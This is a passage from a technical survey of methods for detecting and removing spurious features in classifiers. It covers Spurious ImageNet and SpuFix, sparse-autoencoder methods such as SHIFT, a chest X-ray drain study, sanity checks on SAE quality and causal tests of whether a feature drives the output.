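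The Spurious ImageNet benchmark, built with this procedure, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature without the class object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to give it the wrong label.

The score for a class is the chance that a random test photograph of the class object receives a higher class probability than a random photograph of the feature alone. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that can't tell the two sets apart scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the 100 features. Its last column shows the effect of SpuFix, a repair that removes the flagged components.

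| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
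| EVA-G CLIP | Other large collections, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

All of these networks, both convolutional networks and transformers, rely on the features to some extent. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the training set is the main cause. The improvement from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, fits this explanation. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Some of the benefit disappears with fine-tuning on ImageNet, which lowered ViT-B's score from 0.931 to 0.917.

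A network can score well and still mislabel most photographs that contain only the spurious feature. The ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.93 on "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, but it still labelled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill". The score was high because the network was a little less confident about these than about real quills. For "puck", it scored 0.69 and gave the label to every photograph of ice hockey without a visible puck. The puck is so small in most training photographs that the network may never have learned to recognise it.

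The choice of photographs also affects the comparison. Each photograph had already misled at least two of the same four classifiers, so the benchmark may make those four and closely related models look worse than the rest. It includes only features that the robust network had learned, and the published comparison covers only classifiers from 2023 or earlier. The scores therefore show that many classifiers shared these features at that time, but not how much the strongest image models of 2026 rely on them.

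### SpuFix

Because neural PCA writes the logit as a sum, removing a feature's contribution is simple. If $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of components that people marked as spurious for class $k$, SpuFix replaces the logit with

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\} .$$

In the two-activation example, marking the first component as spurious would subtract 4.2 from the image's logit, lowering it from 4 above the class average to 0.2 below. SpuFix leaves negative contributions unchanged because a large negative value may represent something other than the absence of a feeder.

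The repair needs no retraining and no further labels. On the robust network it improved 95 of the 100 classes. The score for "bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. The initial score was below 0.5, which means that the network had usually been more confident about a storefront that wasn't a bookshop than about a real bookshop. Overall accuracy fell by 0.6 points, partly because some test photographs of classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" don't show the object, and the network had classified them correctly only because of the surroundings.

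Neuhaus and colleagues relied partly on the same values of $\alpha_l$ to choose the test photographs and to define the repair, which could make the test circular. They therefore collected 30 more photographs without using any model.

| Photographs of the feature alone | Wrong labels before SpuFix | Wrong labels after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 feeders ("hummingbird") | 6 | 3 |
| 10 canal-side buildings ("gondola") | 8 | 4 |
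| 10 US flags ("flagpole") | 7 | 0 |

The sample is small, but it shows that the improvement isn't just a product of how they built the benchmark.

To apply SpuFix to another network, they look for a matching direction in its weighted activations $\tilde\psi_k$. This direction is proportional to

$$\sum_{s} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\, \alpha_l(x_s),$$

where the sum runs over the training images of the class. Images in which the robust network responds strongly to the feeder count most, so the sum points towards whatever those images have in common in the new network. The gains are much smaller than on the original network, often less than 0.01 for networks with extensive pretraining. Accuracy hardly changes, so there is little cost, but most of the reliance remains.

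### What these searches can overlook

Because this search needs a robust network, an auditor usually examines a stand-in for the deployed network. The robust ResNet-50 classified 57.4% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 81% to 90% for the ordinary networks in the table. Spurious ImageNet shows that features from the stand-in often appear in other networks, but it does not measure how many features those networks rely on that the stand-in lacks. Robust training discourages reliance on faint patterns, so this search would probably miss cues like the pixel noise that misled the alloy network. SpRAy avoids the problem because it can use attribution maps from the deployed network itself, but whether such maps reveal a signal nobody is looking for needs separate testing.

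All these searches also depend on the person who reviews the results. At forty-five seconds per class, a reviewer spends less than five seconds on each component. In the search by Neuhaus and colleagues, the second person reviewed only the components the first had marked, so they could remove mistakes but not add features the first had missed. Reviewing ImageNet components takes little expertise, since most people know that a feeder isn't part of a hummingbird. An auditor of a medical network would need a specialist's time and might still find features on which specialists disagree.

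Features that aren't objects are even harder to find. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which can't be localized on a heatmap. The first condition in the neural PCA search excludes such features almost by definition, because the synthetic picture has to show an object. Achara and colleagues could use the medical centre as an attribute because they had labels for it. However, differences in staining and scanners affect the whole image, and their maps for tissue samples were mostly diffuse. Turning down the shortcut regions in these samples did not reliably narrow the gap between groups.

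The tumour networks that used signs of microsatellite instability to predict BRAF mutations would be a particularly difficult case. An attribution map might highlight the tumour whether the network relied on signs of the instability or of the mutation, so a pathologist checking the map would see the network using the right part of the slide.

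## What do sparse autoencoders add to the search, and how reliable are their features?

Principal components overlap less than single neurons, but they must be perpendicular, so a layer can't have more components than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has neither limit. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many times more than there are neurons, and describes each input with only a few of them. An auditor can then go through the directions that affect a classifier and mark those that don't belong to the concept.

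### Why single neurons mix core and spurious features

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, according to which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write a layer's activations $h$ as the sum

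$$h = \sum_{j} a_j f_j ,$$

where each $f_j$ is the direction of one feature and $a_j$ is its strength in this input. There are many more features than neurons, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Duck's bill | 1 | 0 |
| Water | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fence | −0.5 | −0.87 |

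The first neuron's activation rises with the bill, a core feature, and falls with water or a fence, both spurious features. An auditor who sets this neuron to zero erases the bill feature and distorts the water feature. PCA can't separate the three features either, because a two-neuron layer has only two perpendicular directions. The layer's activations can still distinguish the three as long as they rarely appear together.

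### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that a developer trains on the activations of another network, which stays unchanged. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations into a long list of numbers $z$. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from this list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

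ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some newer designs replace the second term with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

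In the toy layer, an image with water at strength 2 has the activations $(-1, 1.73)$. An encoder with no bias takes the dot product of these activations with each of the three feature directions, which gives −1 for the bill, 2 for the water and −1 for the fence. After ReLU, only the water latent is active. The decoder multiplies the water direction by 2 and recovers $(-1, 1.73)$. An auditor can remove the water feature without changing the bill feature.

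Real reconstructions are less exact. The difference $h - \hat h$ is the SAE's error, and it can contain features that no latent represents. The loss also doesn't refer to human concepts, so someone has to check whether a latent represents something a person can name.

### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) published the first well-known use of SAEs to remove an unwanted feature, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

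The SHIFT method starts by estimating how much the classifier's loss would change if each latent were set to zero. The SAEs covered several places in every layer, with 64 times as many latents as activations at each place, but only 67 latents had a large enough effect to keep.

The researchers then inspected these 67 latents by hand. For each one, they looked at the passages of ordinary text where it was most active and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. SHIFT sets these 55 latents to zero, and the developer can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

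| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column gives the share of test biographies in which the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% means the output carried no information about gender. The original classifier predicted gender much better than profession.

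The comparison with neurons is the best evidence here that the dictionary helps. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even when they used balanced labels to choose which neurons to ablate, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%, compared with 76.0% when people judged which latents to ablate without those labels.

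The experiment is less convincing as a test of whether the method can find an unknown feature. The people who judged the latents had also built the training set, so they knew that gender was the problem. They chose a task with two professions and an attribute that is easy to recognise in text. SHIFT also leaves the SAE's error in place, and this error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Ablating latents can't remove any information about gender that the error contains.

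### A language model as the judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, which turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. The test, spurious correlation removal, later became part of SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. It gives each SAE the score

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}} ,$$

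where each $A$ is accuracy on balanced data. A score of 0 means that ablation didn't help, and 1 means that it worked as well as training on the right labels. With the profession accuracies from the original experiment, the score is $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or 0.86.

Karvonen and colleagues gave the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the five passages that most activated each latent and the five words the latent most promoted. The judge then rated how strongly the latent related to each concept, from 0 to 4. The researchers also labelled 60 latents themselves and adjusted the prompt where the judge's ratings differed from theirs. The final agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate at best, even though they had tuned the prompt on the same kind of examples.

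The judge also tended to rate latents related to the profession as unrelated. SHIFT ablates whatever looks unrelated, so this error would remove core features. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted any rating above zero as related. They also found that a single SAE of a newer design could do well, whereas the original experiment had needed SAEs throughout the model.

The test can also skip the judge and use a probe trained on the spurious attribute to pick the latents to ablate. Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so this version is useful for comparing SAEs. However, it can't serve as an audit because it needs labels for the attribute that an auditor would be trying to discover.

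### Does SHIFT work on larger models?

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used the same task to compare SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, on models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. CircuitLasso finds candidate latents with a regression that predicts the label from the latents at one layer, under a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. A person then looks through the latents with the largest coefficients for ones that represent gender.

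| Method | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
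| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Ablation had produced most of the improvement on Pythia-70M, but on the Gemma models, ablation alone raised profession accuracy by only three to six points with SHIFT, and most of the improvement came from retraining. One plausible reason is that the old classifier's weights suited activations that still contained gender. After the gender latents are ablated, a new classifier has to fit the biased training labels using what remains, much of which concerns the profession.

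The results also weaken the case for SAEs on this task. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the concept bottleneck classifier, which uses no SAE, did as well on the worst group as the best SAE method. Its only inputs are scores for how closely the model's representation of a text matches each concept on a list. It is therefore limited to the concepts on that list, whereas SAE latents don't have to be named in advance.

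CircuitLasso's main advantage over SHIFT is speed. On the larger model, it selected 59 latents in 107 seconds, while SHIFT selected 71 in 908 seconds. These times don't include a person reading the latents, which is likely to take longer in an audit.

### Choosing latents without a judge

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL+, a method meant to work without a judge or a list of suspected spurious features. It works on image encoders such as CLIP, which classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class.

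DIAL+ collects images that look out of place, either because they lie far from the average of their predicted class or because that class differs from the class of their nearest neighbours. It also finds, for every image, the latents whose removal would change the predicted class. It treats the latents that most often have this effect in the out-of-place images as spurious, and removes the directions they span from those images.

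On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of one CLIP encoder from 31.9% to 69.2%, but that of a smaller one only from 41.4% to 42.3%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 65.5% on photographs of skin lesions, but only from 44.8% to 48.3% on COVID-19 X-rays. The X-ray figures match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, so that gain may come from a single image.

The uneven results aren't surprising, since removing a latent for a genuine feature, such as the bird's bill, can also change a prediction. DIAL+ has no information about what the label means and relies on the guess that latents that strongly influence predictions on odd-looking images are spurious.

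### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The most complete attempt so far to combine an SAE with an automated judge is the chest X-ray study by Fel and colleagues, published in November 2026. They tried to repair the collapsed-lung classifier that had reached only 33.3% worst-group accuracy. Its training set contained 576 patients with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and 576 with neither, so drains predicted the label perfectly.

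The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the classifier encoder's activations, with 12,288 latents and 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 latents whose activation best separated the two classes in the confounded training set. This step was likely to retain latents for drains, the disease, and anything else that differed between the classes.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then judged each of the 120 latents in a separate request. It saw the five training X-rays in which the latent was most active, with the responsible regions highlighted. It did not see any drain labels or learn which class the latent was associated with. Fel and colleagues compared two prompts:

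- One prompt explained that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a chest drain, and asked whether the latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. The model gave 24 latents at least 8 out of 10.
- The other asked only whether the latent marked something that wasn't evidence of a collapsed lung but might correlate with the label. This time 38 latents got at least 8, and 18 of them were also among the 24.

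The latents flagged with the general prompt included ones for drains, heart monitor electrodes, text burned into the image and the black borders around it. The prompt didn't mention drains, but it gave "medical devices or hardware" as an example of a spurious cue. The task would have been harder without that example.

### From flagged latents to a repaired classifier

Fel and colleagues used the flagged latents to sort a separate set of 600 X-rays, without ablating the latents. The set contained 150 images for each combination of lung and drain status. The researchers scored each image by how active the flagged latents were. From the 300 X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, they put the 120 highest-scoring images in one group and the 120 lowest-scoring in another, and they did the same for the 300 X-rays of patients without one.

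Subtracting the average activations of the low-scoring images from those of the high-scoring ones gives a direction that represents the suspected cue. Because images are compared only with others of the same diagnosis, the disease itself mostly cancels out. Further directions came from pairing high- and low-scoring images and finding the main ways in which the difference between the two images varied from pair to pair. Adding seven of these to the first direction gave an eight-dimensional subspace, which worked better than one direction, perhaps because drains enter the chest on different sides and at different angles.

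To check the labels, they compared the subspace with a drain direction computed from human-readable drain annotations. With the general prompt, the subspace scored 0.983, where 1 means that the annotated direction lies entirely inside it. A random eight-dimensional subspace of the encoder's 768 dimensions would score about 0.1. The latents the model picked evidently tracked the drain.

Finally, the researchers retrained the classifier on the confounded X-rays, penalizing it when its output depended on the flagged subspace. In several versions, worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training. The general prompt did about as well as the one that named the drain.

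### The supervision that remained

This procedure is "autonomous" only in how it chooses latents. Balancing the 600 X-rays by drain status required knowing which patients had drains. The sorting step depends on this balance. In the confounded training set, every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain, so sorting those patients by drain latents would only separate conspicuous drains from less conspicuous ones.

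A developer who already has 600 balanced images could refit the last layer on them directly. The latents would be more useful if the same sorting worked on an unlabelled collection with enough exceptions, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The researchers also chose every setting, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which required drain labels for 100 more patients. Without those labels, a developer would have to guess how strong the penalty should be.

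The test set also had 100 patients, 25 in each group. If the true accuracy in a group is 56%, the standard error of the estimate is about 10 percentage points. Fel and colleagues averaged over three training runs, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty, because all three runs used the same test patients. Taking the lowest of the four group accuracies also biases the result downward. If a classifier were right 65% of the time in every group, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 55%.

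The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can recognise a drain among 120 latents, and the comparison with annotations independently supports this. It is reasonable evidence that the penalty helps, since the improvement over 33.3% is more than twenty points. It isn't evidence that the repaired classifier is better than one trained on balanced data.

### Nearly random dictionaries score almost as well

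An auditor who reads latents assumes they correspond to features the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality support this assumption. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which some components were random and stayed fixed, or nearly fixed, during training.

| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline with random components |
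|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the interpretability test, one language model described each latent from examples, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. A dictionary can apparently score high even if its directions have hardly moved from their random starting points.

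The "nearly random" baseline that came closest on most tests could still learn a good deal. Each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allowed it to turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's encoder was also free to learn.

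Completely fixed directions did worse. They reconstructed 0.58 of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 at changing single facts, while trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 in the same settings. Training seems to help, but an interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence that a latent reflects the network rather than the dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that new designs should beat these baselines. None of their four evaluations tested spurious correlation removal, so it is still unknown whether a nearly random dictionary would also have passed SHIFT.

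### Latents that are missing

The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, then counted how many of the true feature directions it found.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The three other designs reconstructed about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one found just 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the other designs found between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent.

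This is a serious problem for audits, because a spurious feature can be rare overall and still determine the prediction for one class. Hummingbirds are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so if feeders appeared only in the 15% of hummingbird photographs that clearly show one, they would be in about 0.015% of all ImageNet images. In the artificial data, an SAE that found the most common 9% of features would miss everything that appears in fewer than about 2.6% of inputs. If it found the most common 43%, the cut-off would be about 0.09%, which is still higher than the feeder's frequency. Frequencies in artificial data don't translate directly to photographs, but a dictionary trained on a broad collection of images could easily lack a latent for the feeder.

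The dictionary also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and Korznikov and colleagues cite this among the evidence that SAEs are sensitive to their starting weights. Two auditors with equally good SAEs could therefore read different lists of latents for the same network. Training several SAEs and combining the lists would help, but it would take more computing and reading time. Finding no suspicious latent in a list doesn't rule out a spurious feature in the network.

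### Latents that merge two features or stay inactive

A single latent may combine the core feature with the spurious one. In the toy layer, suppose every image used to train the SAE showed a bill and water together, each at strength 1. Their directions add up to $(0.5, 0.87)$, a vector of length 1. Two separate latents could represent this with a total activation of 2, while one latent pointing in the combined direction would need an activation of only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours one latent for "bill with water", and an auditor couldn't remove the water without removing the bill.

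Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about gender and profession in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. If the two are strongly correlated in the data used to train or interpret an SAE, a latent that seems to link them may behave differently on other data. They cite a 2024 case in which a latent for refusing requests found in chat conversations didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Training the SAE on broader data than the classifier's training set reduces this risk if the broader data include enough exceptions to the correlation.

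The problem also affects how a judge reads latents. In the chest X-ray study, the judge saw images from the training set. If a latent responded to the collapsed lung, its example images would probably have shown drains as well, so the judge could distinguish it from a latent for drains only by looking at the highlighted regions. Highlighting works for a tube that is visible across the chest, but it would help much less with a difference in exposure that affects the whole image.

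A latent with the right direction can also fail a causal test. Suppose a latent's decoder direction exactly matches the direction for a feeder, but its encoder bias is so negative that it activates only when the feeder's strength exceeds 1. At a strength of 0.8, the latent stays at zero, so ablating it changes nothing. The classifier can still use the feeder because the information remains in the SAE's error, so an auditor who relied on this ablation would wrongly clear the feature.

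Yalavarthi and colleagues found some evidence that setting the spurious latents to zero leaves part of a feature behind. Removing the whole subspace they span worked much better in the experiments. One explanation the team offered is that other latents, which the search hadn't identified, carry some of the same feature. However, removing a subspace can damage core features whose directions lie close to it.

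### Can automated labels be trusted?

Nobody can read millions of latents, so developers use language models to describe them and other language models to score the descriptions. The scoring can itself rely on shortcuts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored scores on Neuronpedia, a public website that documents SAE latents.

In the most affected test, a language model is given a description of a latent and a short passage with some words marked, and classifies whether the marked words fit the description. The latent is active in some passages and inactive in the others. The test software marked an average of 3.6 words in the inactive passages and 1.9 in the active ones. A rule that used the number of marks in the inactive passages, without the description, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language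 models, which were given the description.

Chen also tested a simpler rule that calculates the number of marks from the passages. On 500 new latents, it reached 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on a small set of latents from Gemma.

These numbers don't show that the language models were counting marks. Chen looked for signs of this in two of them and found none, and correcting the marks didn't change the overall score of the one model retested. On ordinary passages without these cues, one model's predictions of a latent's activation correlated with the real values at 0.331 when it read the right description and at 0.013 when it read another latent's. The descriptions therefore contain some information, but not much. Chen concludes that the absolute scores are a poor measure of how good a description is, but that this doesn't show published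 rankings of SAEs to be wrong.

Labels for image latents are harder to check automatically. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted description scoring to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A language model reads captions of small patches from five images that strongly activate a latent and proposes a description. A model then uses this description to predict the latent's activation in the patches of ten other images. A user study supported the resulting score as a measure of interpretability. The standard measures of SAE quality did not correlate with this score or with one another.

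An auditor therefore can't use published quality measures to pick a trustworthy SAE for images. It seems safer to test a latent's label on new images, including some that separate the likely explanations for its activation. For a latent labelled "chest drain", these would be images of patients with a drain and a healthy lung, and of patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

### Negative results with known concepts

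Other doubts come from comparing SAEs with ordinary probes. Korznikov et al. cite two 2025 papers, by Kantamneni et al. and Heindrich et al., as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. They cite other papers from the same year that report disappointing results in practical applications.

There are two reasons to expect this when the data change. An ordinary probe can use every activation, whereas a probe restricted to a few latents loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. And if the SAE splits one concept across many latents, the few that work best on one dataset may work poorly on the next. A developer who already suspects a spurious feature and has labels for it should probably start with an ordinary probe.

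These results are less damaging for a search, because a probe can't find a concept nobody has labelled. The strongest case for SAEs is that they give an auditor a readable list to start from, even if the list is incomplete and some entries are misleading. The chest X-ray study used its SAE in roughly this way. The latents pointed to drains, and the researchers then computed the direction to penalise from the activations of real images. Errors in individual latents mattered less because each image's score was averaged over 24 or 38 latents.

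## How can a suspected feature be shown to drive the output?

Finding a latent for chest drains shows that the network encodes drains, but not that its diagnosis depends on them. SHIFT chose latents by their estimated effect on the loss. The chest X-ray study instead chose latents that separated the two classes, which any feature correlated with the label can do, even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

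To show that a network relies on a feature, the auditor has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. The easiest tests change the network's activations. Tests that change the input take more work but give stronger evidence, because they don't assume that the auditor has found the right direction inside the network. The most direct evidence of harm comes from real inputs that contain the feature without the class object, since such inputs could occur in use.

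### Changing the activations

Let $s(z)$ be the score that a network computes from the activations $z$ at some layer, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1 that represents the suspected feature. The dot product $\langle z, v\rangle$ is the amount of the feature in this input. Fel and colleagues compare several measures of how much the score depends on it, including these four:

- **Gradient:** $\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle$, the rate at which the score changes as the activations start to move along $v$.
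- **Gradient times input:** the gradient multiplied by the amount of the feature.
- **Deletion:** the original score minus the score after setting the amount to zero.
- **Swap:** the change in the score after replacing the amount with the amount from another example.

For example, a linear score with weights $(1, 2)$ on the activation $(3, 0.5)$ is $3 + 2 \times 0.5 = 4$. The direction is $(0, 1)$, and for the swap, the other example's activation has a second coordinate of −1.5.

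| Measure | Calculation | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | second weight | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | second weight × 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Deletion | score minus score at (3, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Swap | score at (3, −1.5) minus score | −4 | 0 |

With weights $(1, 0)$, every measure is zero, although a probe could still read the feature from the second activation.

Fel and colleagues prove that the measures agree in this way for every linear score, as long as the activations vary along $v$. Each measure, when squared and averaged over examples, equals a positive constant times $\langle w, v\rangle^2$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. The averaging matters because deleting the feature from an input that doesn't contain it has no effect on the score, whatever the weight.

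The measures can conflict when the score isn't linear. Suppose the score rises with the second activation but levels off at 1, and that activation is 3 for this input. The gradient is zero because a small change has no effect, but deletion lowers the score from 1 to 0. An auditor who used only the gradient would wrongly rule out the feature. Gradients can rank thousands of candidates with little compute, but deletion or a swap gives better evidence about any one of them.

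### Detecting a feature and changing it can need different directions

All four measures depend on $v$. A probe is one way to choose it, but a probe finds the direction from which the feature is easiest to read, which may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the feature changes.

In a toy bird classifier, let the first activation be *bird + background* and the second be *background* alone, where each is +1 or −1 and the two are independent. Changing the background from land to water raises both activations by 2, so the activations vary along $(1, 1)$. The best probe for the background uses the direction $(0, 1)$, because the first activation also depends on the bird. Now compare two sets of weights, leaving $(1,1)$ unscaled for simplicity:

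| Weights | What the score equals | Gradient along (0, 1) | Gradient along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | bird + background | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | bird | −1 | 0 |

The probe's direction misses the classifier that relies on the background and wrongly flags the one that doesn't. In general, the best linear probe points along $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This matches $v$ if the activations vary equally in every direction, which is unlikely in a real network.

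A difference of means recovers the direction of variation by subtracting the average activations without the feature from the average with it. In the toy classifier, the averages are $(1, 1)$ on water and $(-1, -1)$ on land, so the difference points along $(1, 1)$. The method requires examples in which the bird and the background vary independently. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, the difference would point along $(2, 1)$ and mix the bird with the background.

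Fel and colleagues tested how much the choice of direction matters by training classifiers on a frozen image encoder and penalising reliance on one direction. The training images came from Waterbirds, and the background always matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalised direction was the difference of means and about 80% when it came from an ordinary probe fitted to the same balanced images. It was only a little over 60% with the direction that best separates the two backgrounds by least squares.

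The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders. The encoder detects a feature, while the decoder provides the direction used to add it back to the activations. Fel and colleagues recommend using the decoder's direction to control how much a model relies on a feature, and the same reasoning supports using it to test that reliance.

Even when the deleted direction is the right one, a deletion that changes nothing doesn't prove that the network ignores the feature. Fel and colleagues trained a network while erasing the linearly readable traces of the background at a middle layer. A new linear probe at that layer scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. The background was still encoded in how the activations varied together, and later layers could turn that back into a linearly readable direction.

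### Adding the signal to an input

Tests on the input avoid the question of direction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a *spurious score* for a signal $c$ that goes with class $j$ in the training data:

$$\text{score} = P\big(\text{prediction for } x \text{ with } c \text{ added} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \ne j\big),$$

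where $x$ is an input that doesn't contain the signal. The score is the share of these inputs that switch to class $j$ when someone adds the signal. For example, suppose a network estimates age from X-rays of the hand, and a hospital tag appeared only on training images of children before puberty. The network puts 800 untagged test images in older age groups. If pasting the tag onto them moves 720 to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9.

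Adebayo and colleagues call a network "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for any of their three planted signals (a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background). They call it "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. These cut-offs gave them clear cases for testing whether explanations reveal such signals, but an auditor will also meet networks that score in between. The score also counts only changes of label, so a tag that raised the probability of "pre-puberty" from 5% to 45% in every image might leave the score at zero.

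The spurious score tests whether a signal is sufficient to produce a label, while removing the signal tests whether it is necessary. The noise test on drakes could show only necessity. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the copyright tag on horse photographs both ways, which makes that case unusually convincing.

Covering part of an image can lower a score just because the image now looks odd, so a removal test needs a control. Fel and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise chainsaw photographs by the saw and another to recognise them by the wood. They compared masking each region with masking an equal area elsewhere. Masking the wood lowered the wood-based classifier's class logit by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. For the saw-based classifier, masking the saw lowered the logit by about 63%. Because the researchers had chosen what each classifier should use, the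 experiment also checks that the masking test finds reliance where it exists.

### Real images that contain only the feature

A pasted tag looks much like a real one, but a pasted feeder may have odd edges or lighting. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting real photographs of empty feeders. If the network mislabels one of these, an unnatural image cannot be the cause.

The classifier also mislabels photographs of bees on feeders, which is stronger evidence of a fault than its "hummingbird" label for feeders alone, because ImageNet has a class for bees but none for bird feeders. When shown only a feeder, the classifier has to choose some other class, and "hummingbird" may be a sensible guess, although high confidence in that guess would still be a fault.

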